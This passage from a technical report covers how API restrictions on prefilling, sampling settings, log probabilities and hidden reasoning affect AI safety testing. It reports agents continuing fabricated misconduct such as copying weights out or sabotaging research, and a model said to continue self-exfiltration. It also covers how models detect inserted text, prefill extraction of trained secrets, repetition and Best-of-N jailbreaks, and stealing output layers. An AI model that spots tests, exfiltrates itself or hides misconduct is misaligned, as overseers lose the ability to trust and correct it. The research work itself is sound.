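In the hypothetical model described earlier, safety training affected only the opening words of responses, and the model began to comply with just 1% of harmful requests. To see what follows 50 compliant openings, an evaluator would need about 5,000 requests without prefilling, but only 50 with it.

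### Putting a model in the middle of misconduct

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and colleagues test whether a model continues misconduct that it appears to have begun. Four of the six authors work at the UK's AISI. They used 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) does something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server or sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic.

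The researchers cut each transcript just before a later act of misconduct and gave the tested model everything up to that point as its own history. The model wrote one more message, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that message continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the earlier misconduct about 94% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. Far fewer replies acknowledged the misconduct. Claude Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%, and most models were below 10%. An agent that returns to its proper task without mentioning the misconduct passes the first measure, but its user never learns that something went wrong.

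This test inserts complete messages into the conversation, so it uses fabricated history, although researchers often call it prefilling. Because the messages are complete, the test works on GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI blocks partly written replies.

The test is hard to cheat if the model can't tell a false history from a real one. To hide bad intentions, a model would have to object to misconduct in every false history but never to misconduct it had really begun.

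Developers use similar tests. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had started one. Wang and colleagues also cite evaluations that involve prefilling in the 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and in an AISI report. In that report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage.

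### Finishing a confession

A model may know something that it was trained not to admit. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built such models so that they could check an auditor's guesses against a known answer. They trained open-weight models to keep three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word such as "gold" but never said it.
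- **The user's gender.** Another version of Gemma 2 9B fitted its advice to a man or to a woman, but denied knowing which the user was.
- **An instruction.** Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but refused to reveal it.

The researchers gave a smaller model, the auditor, the secret-keeper's answer to a direct question and whatever each technique had extracted. The auditor then guessed the secret. For prefilling, the researchers began the secret-keeper's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue.

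With prefilling, the auditor identified the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The tasks differed in difficulty, since a random guess at the gender is right half the time, and the auditor had five guesses at the instruction. Prefilling was much less effective at revealing the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because training had strongly suppressed the English word itself, and their results improved when they also asked for the word in another language.

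White-box methods, which read the model's activations, helped the auditor less than prefilling did. The researchers suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Prefilling prevents the refusal and makes the model produce the most likely ending to the prefilled sentence.

A related technique did about as well on the same two secrets. The researchers wrote the start of the user's next message, "Yes, it's:", and had the model complete it. The idea is that secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant's side of a conversation. But the technique requires a server that will continue an unfinished user message, and ordinary chat APIs don't allow this.

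These secrets came from a single round of training, and a real model's secrets might be harder to extract. Cywiński and colleagues also concede that a questioner might have uncovered the experimental ones in a longer conversation, so the experiment doesn't establish that an auditor needs prefilling.

Evidence on more realistic secrets is weaker. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, then tested whether auditors could find it. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own hidden objectives, prefilling recovered only partial hints about that objective. The same paper mentions a clearer success, in which prefilling got the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to discuss politically sensitive topics it had been trained to avoid.

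An auditor who doesn't already know the secret can be misled, because a model that has to finish "My secret is:" may invent one. The opening can also suggest the answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to turn the question into an unfinished sentence without adding information. For example, a question about how human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees becomes "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees". The model has to supply the description, which the auditor still has to check against other evidence.

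### Can a model tell that someone else wrote its words?

The main doubt about these methods is whether the model believes it wrote the inserted text. If it doesn't, its behaviour in the test may differ from its behaviour after a real mistake. Wang and colleagues call the ability to notice inserted text "prefill awareness". The six-author paper listed on AISI's website is the same study. Four of the six had published a shorter account in March, *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), which described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

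To measure whether a model notices inserted text, the team needed questions on which it has a consistent preference but no strong reason to object to the other answer. They wrote 1,527 harmless choices, such as tea or coffee, asked each one in seven wordings, and kept those on which the tested model always chose the same option. They then inserted text arguing for the other option in one of three places: the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its reply, or a complete earlier reply. Finally, they told the model that someone might have inserted text and asked whether all of its previous words were its own.

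The researchers measured detection and resistance separately. Detection means that the model said the text was not its own. Resistance means that it moved away from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it said anything about the source. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Where the inserted text stood | Detected | Detected when the text imitated the model's usual replies | Resisted but not detected | Detected but not resisted |
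|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 6% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 0% | 12% | 28% |
| A complete earlier reply | 9% | 0% | 28% | 4% |

Opus 4.5 never misclassified its own text as altered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected more alterations than Opus 4.5, catching 89% of the altered reasoning and 66% of the altered openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the alterations.

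The figures for reasoning are partly an artefact of the method, because the researchers couldn't write into the hidden reasoning of closed models and instead put a visible reasoning section at the start of the reply. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had caught inserted reasoning, it cited the odd structure 97% of the time. For altered openings, it mostly cited a style unlike its own.

Style also explains the third column of the table. For the main test, the researchers instructed Opus 4.5 to write the inserted text. When they also gave it five of its ordinary replies to imitate, detection almost disappeared, and Sonnet 4.5's detection rates fell to 4% for reasoning and 3% for openings. When a different model reworded the text, the three Claude models detected it more often, but Gemini 3 Flash did not.

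Opus 4.5 detected many more insertions when the researchers let it reason before answering or gave it a list of signs to look for. In the most favourable version, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning. The percentages in the table are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the model can detect.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) partly explains how a model could notice that text was prefilled. The study measured the entropy of each next-token prediction in open-weight models, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. After post-training, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. Each of five large models was also more certain when reading its own replies than another model's replies to the same questions. Part of the mechanism seems to be an internal signal of how surprising the last token was.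 Inserted text contains more tokens that the model would not have chosen, and these make its next predictions less certain.

A prefilled opening can affect what follows even if the model never reports it. G. and Lindsey found that models can also report when someone has prefilled their reply, but through a different internal mechanism. A model's answer to "did you write this?" is therefore an incomplete measure of whether the inserted text has affected it.

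### What this does to the test results

In the misconduct test, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88% of transcripts when the researchers asked it afterwards. Suppose a model recognises a share q of the histories as false. The share of transcripts in which it continues the misconduct is

m = q · c₁ + (1 − q) · c₂

where c₁ is how often it continues a history that it knows to be false, and c₂ is how often it continues one that it takes for its own. Evaluators measure m but want to know c₂. Take q = 0.88 and an invented score of m = 0.08. If recognition makes no difference, c₂ is also 8%. If the model never continues a history that it recognises as false, c₂ is 0.08 / 0.12, or 67%. The same good score could come from a model that rarely continues its own misconduct or from one that usually does.

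The higher figure is a worst case, and several of the paper's other findings suggest that the truth is less alarming. The 88% has no control group, because the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really misbehaved, and the model might have disowned those too. In a separate test on software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. A model that disowns every transcript will be right about the false ones even if it can't recognise them as false.

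Models also rarely mention suspected tampering unless asked about it. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant reply in most of the test versions, and showed them to 14 models. When they asked how likely it was that a given reply had a different source, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66, and GPT-4.1 mini fell below chance at 0.34. But when they asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. The tested models hadn't written the original conversations, so the experiment measures whether a model can spot a reply that doesn't match the others. This makes it easier to compare models, but it is a less direct test of whether a model recognises its own words.

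When a model resists inserted text without detecting that someone else wrote it, that supports the tests' validity. The researchers repeated the preference experiment with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as seeking power. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its detection fell almost to chance. When it objected, it blamed a leading question or its own earlier mistake, and almost never suggested that someone else had written the text. In those cases the model seems to have resisted because it disagreed with the inserted text, which is what an evaluator hopes to measure.

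Some of the models' apparent awareness of prefilling came from faults in the test software. Inspect, the AISI evaluation program the researchers used, had attached hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when reloading them. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but Opus 4.5 could see them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's results on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. Other models judged whether work was their own by whether it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed Claude Sonnet 4.5's successful programming work as its own and said it remembered the whole thinking process.

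Evaluators can correct some of these problems by having the inserted text imitate the tested model's style, inspecting the raw requests for stray formatting, and reporting detection and resistance separately. Wang and colleagues also want developers to measure prefill awareness before they release a model. None of this would prove that a model treats a false history as real, since it might detect the insertion without reporting it. A low detection rate is better evidence when the model has had room to reason and a clear description of what to look for.

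The same doubt affects AI control, a group of methods for using a model safely even if it might be working against its operators. Some of these methods replace a suspicious output with a safer one and let the model continue. A model that detects the replacement learns something about the safeguards.

### Who can still run these tests

The 2026 studies mostly relied on access that anyone could get. G. and Lindsey ran open-weight models. For the preference experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether 75 combinations of model and provider, from 14 developers, would continue three unfinished sentences. Only 23 continued all three. The researchers then dropped models with too few steady preferences, leaving eight. They accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's standard developer software and the others through OpenRouter.

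Their experiment also shows that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all accepted prefilled replies at the time, which is unclear from Anthropic's release notes. They could test Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 only with complete earlier replies or whole transcripts.

Whether prefilling works can depend on the provider as well as the model. Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, lists OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic (for Claude 4.6) as providers that block prefilling, but found other providers that accepted it for both closed and open-weight models.

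A developer runs its own models' weights, so it can prefill them even if its public API doesn't allow it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company ran every evaluation itself except those by named outside testers, including AISI. Such partners may see a model before its release, as Souly and colleagues did with Opus 4.5. But early access doesn't automatically include prefilling, and the developer would have to enable it. Everyone else can no longer test Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 by prefilling them directly.

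A fabricated conversation history can replace prefilling for some purposes. Outsiders can still give most closed models a false record of misconduct and see what they do next, so the 500-transcript test doesn't depend on prefilling. In the preference experiment, Opus 4.5 was much less likely to detect a fabricated complete earlier reply than a prefilled opening. Anthropic's check for edited conversations on Claude Opus 5.5 shouldn't stop an entirely invented history, though it may sound less like the model.

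Altering earlier turns in a conversation is a poor substitute for prefilling when eliciting hidden knowledge, because the model starts its next reply afresh and can refuse again. *Spilling the Beans* could use only altered turns on OpenAI's models, and treated this as the weaker method. To estimate how much weaker, it tested prefilled replies on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since retired from its API.

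Open-weight models are the better choice for developing methods. Cywiński and colleagues needed them because they had to train the secrets into the models and read their activations. But results from open-weight models can mislead researchers about prefill awareness. The three models in the preference experiment detected almost nothing, and PulseAugur's news summary *LLMs fail to reliably self-report adversarial prefill attacks, study finds* describes a study in which none of ten open-weight models reliably recognised prefilled answers. G. and Lindsey found that the drop in entropy on a model's own text was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A test that works on a small open-weight model because the model doesn't detect the prefill may therefore fail on a much larger closed one. Without prefilling, outsiders can't check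 whether a current Claude model would detect an altered opening.

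## Sampling controls, rare failures and repeatable experiments

Anthropic withdrew sampling controls ten weeks after it withdrew prefilling. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June with the same rule, and its *Migration guide* lists the rule for Opus 5 too. Anthropic had already narrowed the controls once, when it told developers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both.

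According to the migration guide, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both reject prefilled replies, a point the release notes leave open.

OpenAI fixes the sampling settings only while a model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. Some earlier flagships could run without reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" as a reasoning effort for the whole GPT-5.6 family, and a user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p at that effort level.

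### The reasons given and the likely ones

Neither company explains the restriction in its guides. Anthropic recommends steering the model with prompts and adds that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". That plays down the loss for one group of users but doesn't explain the change. Google gives a technical reason for its own restriction, saying that its models manage their own sampling.

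There is a plausible technical argument for restricting sampling settings on reasoning models in particular. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. The model therefore learns to continue text sampled at the settings used in training. At another temperature it has to continue somewhat different text, and an odd token early in a long chain of reasoning can affect everything after it. Developers in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* guessed at similar reasons, such as keeping the reasoning stable, but nobody from OpenAI confirmed them there.

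This argument fits OpenAI's rule well, because OpenAI allows the settings again when reasoning is off, but it fits Anthropic's rule badly. Opus 4.7 reasoned only when a request asked it to, yet it rejected the settings either way. Customers can also switch reasoning off on Opus 5 at all but the two highest effort levels, and Anthropic mentions no exception for those requests.

None of these guides gives a security reason. Opus 4.7 also introduced real-time safeguards against cyber misuse, but a shared release is weak evidence that the two changes had the same motive. Another possible motive is protecting Anthropic's text watermark.

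The range of temperatures that Anthropic removed also counts against a security motive. Its API had accepted temperatures from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. The new rule left only the most random setting, which an attacker looking for a rare reply would choose.

### Why a fixed temperature doesn't stop repetition

The main evidence that sampling settings can weaken safeguards is old and comes from open-weight models. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) changed only how 11 models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, generated text. In some cases, the share of harmful requests that produced harmful replies rose from 0% to more than 95%. These models had much weaker safety training than current closed models, but the result shows that a model can look safe at one setting and fail at another.

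Fixing the settings prevents that search over settings, but an attacker can still send the same request again. If each attempt fails safely with probability 1 − p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63.2% |

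A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 thus appears at least once in 1,000 attempts with a probability of 63%.

Temperature affects this by changing p. Suppose a reply depends on a single choice between a refusing token and a complying one, and the complying token has a probability of 0.001 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 its probability would be 0.031, and an attacker would reach the same 63% in about 32 attempts. At temperature 0.5 its probability would be about one in a million, and the attacker would need about a million attempts. A company could therefore make attacks by plain repetition much harder by fixing the temperature well below 1. The companies seem to have fixed it at 1 instead. Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1, and sample GPT-5 replies in Microsoft's documentation report a temperature and a top-p of 1.0.

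Even a low fixed temperature would not stop an attacker who varies the request, because this approach doesn't depend on randomness in the output. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each harmful request. At least one version succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with the number of attempts roughly as a power law, which is more gradual than the formula predicts for a single value of p. The likely reason is that p differs between requests. The formula applies to one request at a time, so using an average p can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.01 and the other half never succeed. The average p is 0.005, for which the formula predicts 99.3% success after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure would be 50%.

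In Franco's 2026 study of text-only attacks, a search over many rewordings succeeded on 8.5% of harmful requests to Opus 4.8, which rejects custom sampling values. This is far below the 2024 figures, though the studies used different requests and judges. Better safety training could explain the drop, as could the fact that such a search usually makes far fewer attempts. Fixed sampling settings are unlikely to be the cause, since they leave Claude at the default it always had. A provider can limit repeated attempts more directly by counting suspicious requests and banning accounts.

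### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

The same formula limits what safety testers can conclude. If a tester sends 1,000 requests and sees no failures, p could still be as high as 0.003, because about 5% of such tests would miss a failure with that probability. In general, n requests without a failure put a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. With a failure rate of 0.003, a model that handles a million similar requests a day would fail about 3,000 times.

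Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a small test. They give each query an "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a negligible one, so the risk at large scale comes mainly from the few worst queries. Their method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries grows. If p is the highest probability among n queries, then

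−log(−log p)

rises roughly in a straight line with log n. The tester fits the line to a small sample and extends it.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 5, and on this line each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 5/6. After three more increases it is 2.9, so the forecast for the worst of a million queries is about 0.0013. A tester who stopped at 1,000 queries and assumed that 10⁻⁵ was the worst case would be more than a hundredfold below that forecast.

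Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, when the number of queries grew by up to a thousandfold. The method assumes that test queries resemble those in real use, which isn't true when an attacker searches for queries that trigger these behaviours.

Testers can make this kind of forecast at a fixed temperature, because they want the probabilities at the setting customers get. But without log probabilities, outsiders need millions of samples per query to measure a probability of 10⁻⁶.

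### Randomness in jailbreak measurements

Randomness also makes published attack results hard to compare. Suppose a jailbreak prompt works half the time. It has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. A paper could truthfully report either number as the success rate, but an attacker who can recognise a useful reply needs the prompt to work only once.

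Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, measured how much such choices matter. They ran four known attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A judge model, one of two versions of Llama Guard, classified each reply as harmful or harmless. Judge models also sample their verdicts, so they can label the same reply harmful on one run and harmless on the next.

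| What the researchers changed | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Ten harmful verdicts required instead of one | 12 to 24 points lower |
| Judge's temperature raised from 0 to 1 | 15 to 54 points lower |
| Attacked model's temperature raised from 0 to 1 | At most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Random seed of the attack | Usually up to 20 points, 50 in the worst case |

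When the judge's temperature was 0, requiring ten verdicts instead of one made no difference. The 12 to 24 points therefore came from the judge's randomness, not the attacked model. The judge's temperature had the largest effect on an attack named Crescendo, whose success rate fell from 86% to 32% when all ten verdicts had to agree.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that one-verdict scores are inflated. This depends partly on their definition of success, which requires ten harmful verdicts in a row and so can also reject real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time, the reply passes all ten checks only about 60% of the time. A majority vote would be less biased in either direction, and running the judge at temperature 0 would at least make the verdicts repeatable.

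How the attacked model's temperature affects jailbreak success bears directly on the security case for fixing that temperature. In their experiments, Monteuuis and colleagues found no effect as large or as regular as the one they suggest early in the paper, where a jailbreak might succeed 10% of the time at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1. When the attack searched for prompts, a higher temperature helped it slightly against the 70-billion-parameter model and had no clear effect on smaller ones.

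Mixed results like these are to be expected, because a higher temperature makes a model stray more often from its most likely reply. This helps the attacker if that reply is a refusal and hinders the attacker if it is harmful. The test was also small, with ten prompts in at least part of the experiment and five seeds per attack. If each rate rests on 50 trials, an 18-point difference between two rates near 50% is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

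### Why temperature 0 never guaranteed the same reply

The same request often produces different replies even at temperature 0, where the server always takes the token with the highest logit, because the logits themselves vary slightly. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

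A model's logits come from many such sums, and the order of the additions can change with the server's load and hardware. These changes also cause the noise that auditors have to average out of log probabilities.

These differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But if the top two tokens have logits of 12.500 and 12.499, a change of 0.002 reverses their order and the server picks the other token. The model then continues from different text, so the replies can diverge completely. If this happens at one token in 10,000, about 10% of 1,000-token replies will differ from a reference copy. Reasoning makes replies longer, which raises the chance that they diverge. Monteuuis and colleagues also saw some of their open-weight models vary at temperature 0.

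Anthropic is therefore right that the setting never guaranteed determinism, but it removed most of the randomness. One developer in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* complained that many real applications rely on "more deterministic responses". A reply that stays the same nine times out of ten is much easier to test against than one that is sampled anew each time.

### What researchers lose

The most common loss is the ability to make comparisons with few requests. Suppose a researcher tests two prompts on the same 200 questions, and at temperature 1 the model has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. With one run per question, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and the difference between the scores a standard error of 4.6. A real improvement of 3 points would be too small to distinguish from this noise. Ten runs per question cut the standard error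 of the difference to about 1.4 points, but require 4,000 requests instead of 400. At temperature 0, one run per question would remove nearly all of this noise, although it would measure only the model's most likely replies.

Researchers also can't check whether behaviour holds across settings. Such tests help distinguish misconduct the model is most inclined towards, which appears at temperature 0, from occasional slips that appear only at higher temperatures, and the two may need different remedies. The tests matter less in practice when customers can't change the settings either, because the model then runs only at its defaults. But nobody outside the companies could repeat the temperature experiments of Huang or Monteuuis and colleagues on GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.

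A high temperature also lets researchers sample unlikely outputs more often. In the earlier example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the probability of a failure from 0.001 to 0.031. A researcher could therefore collect about 31 failures from 1,000 draws instead of one, then weight each by 0.001/0.031 to estimate the failure rate at temperature 1. This requires log probabilities as well as temperature control, and it works best on short outputs, because the ratios multiply over a long reply and become erratic. Claude users lost nothing here, since Anthropic had always capped temperature at 1 and offered no log probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still allow both features with reasoning off.

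For controlled experiments on Claude, researchers can use models older than Opus 4.7, though the results then describe the older model. They also need to check that a setting takes effect. Anthropic's API rejects a custom temperature for Sonnet 5, but according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the same request sent through OpenRouter succeeds and the setting does nothing. Researchers can detect this by asking for a random word 20 times at temperature 0. If the setting works, the model should return the same word nearly every time.

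## Restrictions meant to stop the copying of models

Companies also restrict their APIs to stop rivals from copying their models. A rival can train its own model on the replies or try to recover some of the original model's parameters. Neither requires the model to write anything harmful, so a customer who would never attempt a jailbreak may still try to copy the model.

### How logits reveal a model's width

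Just before a model computes its logits, it holds a list of h numbers that summarises the text so far. The length of this list, h, is the hidden dimension, or width. The model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, its output layer:

z = W · g

Here g is the list of h numbers, W is the output layer and z is the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192.

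Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Call its two internal numbers a and b, and let the output layer turn them into the logits a, b, a + b and a − b. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | a | b | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 0, 5, 5, −5 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third list is twice the second minus the first. Every further prompt will also give some combination of the first two lists. This model's lists of four logits therefore all lie on a plane in four-dimensional space, so its width must be 2. In a model with a width of 2,048, up to 2,048 lists can be independent, and any further list is a combination of those.

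The same lists reveal the output layer, though not completely. If every weight in W doubled and every internal number halved, the logits would stay the same, so an outsider couldn't tell the two versions apart. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, prove that exact recovery is impossible for this reason. They recover W multiplied by an unknown h × h table of numbers.

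### What the researchers recovered

Commercial APIs didn't return complete lists of logits, but customers could reconstruct them by combining top-k log probabilities with logit bias. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested this on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
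| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the output layer only for ada and babbage and later deleted the data.

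Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. They measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 from nearly 6,000 lists of logits, but concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the measurement. This argument is weak because babbage-002 and two of the LLaMA models have widths that aren't powers of two.

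A model's width is a clue to its size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about as many for each token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, its output layer would hold about 410 million numbers, or 6% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the output layer, and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. They considered the result important because nobody had extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed model of this type before.

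### Separating two features instead of removing one

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing their paper, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI kept log probabilities and logit bias but separated them. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer reports that logit bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities the API returned. Users in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, date the change to about 4 March 2024 and connect it with the paper. The same change stopped the two older jailbreaks that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe. Google's change is less clear, because Carlini and colleagues say only that both companies made the extraction harder or more expensive.

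The change took a useful measurement away from some legitimate users. The developer in the first thread had used logit bias to get log probabilities for tokens of their choice, and afterwards could get them only for the tokens the model ranked highest. This particularly affects research on rare answers.

In 2023, OpenAI had also stopped customers from combining log probabilities with "echo", a setting that returned the customer's prompt along with the reply. Together, they gave the log probability of every token in the prompt. Customers could still use each separately. Carlini and colleagues mention this as a defence of the same type, without saying what prompted it. Researchers lost a way to score text that the model hadn't written, and the contamination test of Oren and colleagues depends on such scoring.

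The papers discuss several other defences:

| Defence | Effect on extraction | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logit bias from log probabilities | About ten times as expensive | Log probabilities of tokens they choose |
| Remove logit bias | No known method still works | Control over which tokens appear |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents the published attack | The ability to favour a token |
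| Add noise to the logits | Prevents it if there is enough noise | Precision, and possibly quality |
| Add artificial dimensions to the output layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | Almost nothing |

Even a tenfold increase would bring the cost of copying GPT-3.5 Turbo's output layer to between $20,000 and $80,000, which a rival company could easily afford. But withholding log probabilities entirely would add little protection, because the remaining attacks use logit bias and don't need log probabilities. A company worried about its output layer would do better to remove logit bias and keep returning the most likely tokens with their log probabilities.

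Carlini and colleagues also suggest that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak logits over many requests. They didn't test this, and neither Anthropic nor Google gives it as a reason for fixing those settings.

### The same leak as an auditing tool

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should consider not fixing the leak. The space in which a model's logits lie works as a signature, because even a small amount of further training usually changes it. They compared one output from a training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model, with the signatures of that checkpoint and others, and it matched only the checkpoint that had produced it.

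This would help an auditor identify the kind of change as well as detect it. If the logits change but the signature stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Model equality testing can't make this distinction. Finlayson and colleagues also think auditors could recognise LoRA, a form of further training that uses little compute and makes a limited change to the weights, but they left the method for future work.

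They think these benefits outweigh the harm, because knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. Their case is strong for the width alone but weaker for complete lists of logits. They concede that such lists can also make distillation more efficient, although they regard this as an existing threat.

### Distillation and hidden reasoning

A company that wants to copy a model's abilities doesn't need any of its parameters. In distillation, it trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". For each token, training tries to reduce

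L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With log probabilities, the student can learn all three numbers from one reply. With text alone, training treats the token that the teacher happened to draw as having a probability of 1 and the others as having 0, so it takes many replies to convey the same information.

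Withholding log probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, because a student model can still be trained on the original model's text. The most valuable text may be the original model's reasoning, which Anthropic describes as trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning approaches that fail. A student trained on this reasoning can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

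Companies have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the full version. As a result, even researchers who have no interest in copying the model can no longer check whether the reasoning supports the answer, or whether the model considered doing something harmful and decided against it, unless the summary includes the relevant parts.

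According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude's coding and reasoning abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary use by checking accounts individually.

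### Preserved thinking

Because Anthropic's API is stateless, the customer receives the model's encrypted reasoning in "thinking blocks" and sends them back with the rest of the conversation. Since September 2026, Anthropic has tied these blocks to the conversation that produced them, a rule it calls preserved thinking. The API returns an error if the customer has changed the system instruction, the available tools or any message before a block. The customer can still add new messages at the end, or remove all the reasoning up to some point.

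Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives distillation as the reason. Anthropic says distillers often alter conversations to get at the encrypted reasoning, and it wants to make this harder. It acknowledges that people also edit conversations for legitimate purposes, such as shortening them, and offers other ways to do some of these things. Its developer documentation adds a reason closer to ordinary security, which is that nobody should be able to reuse reasoning under different and possibly hostile instructions.

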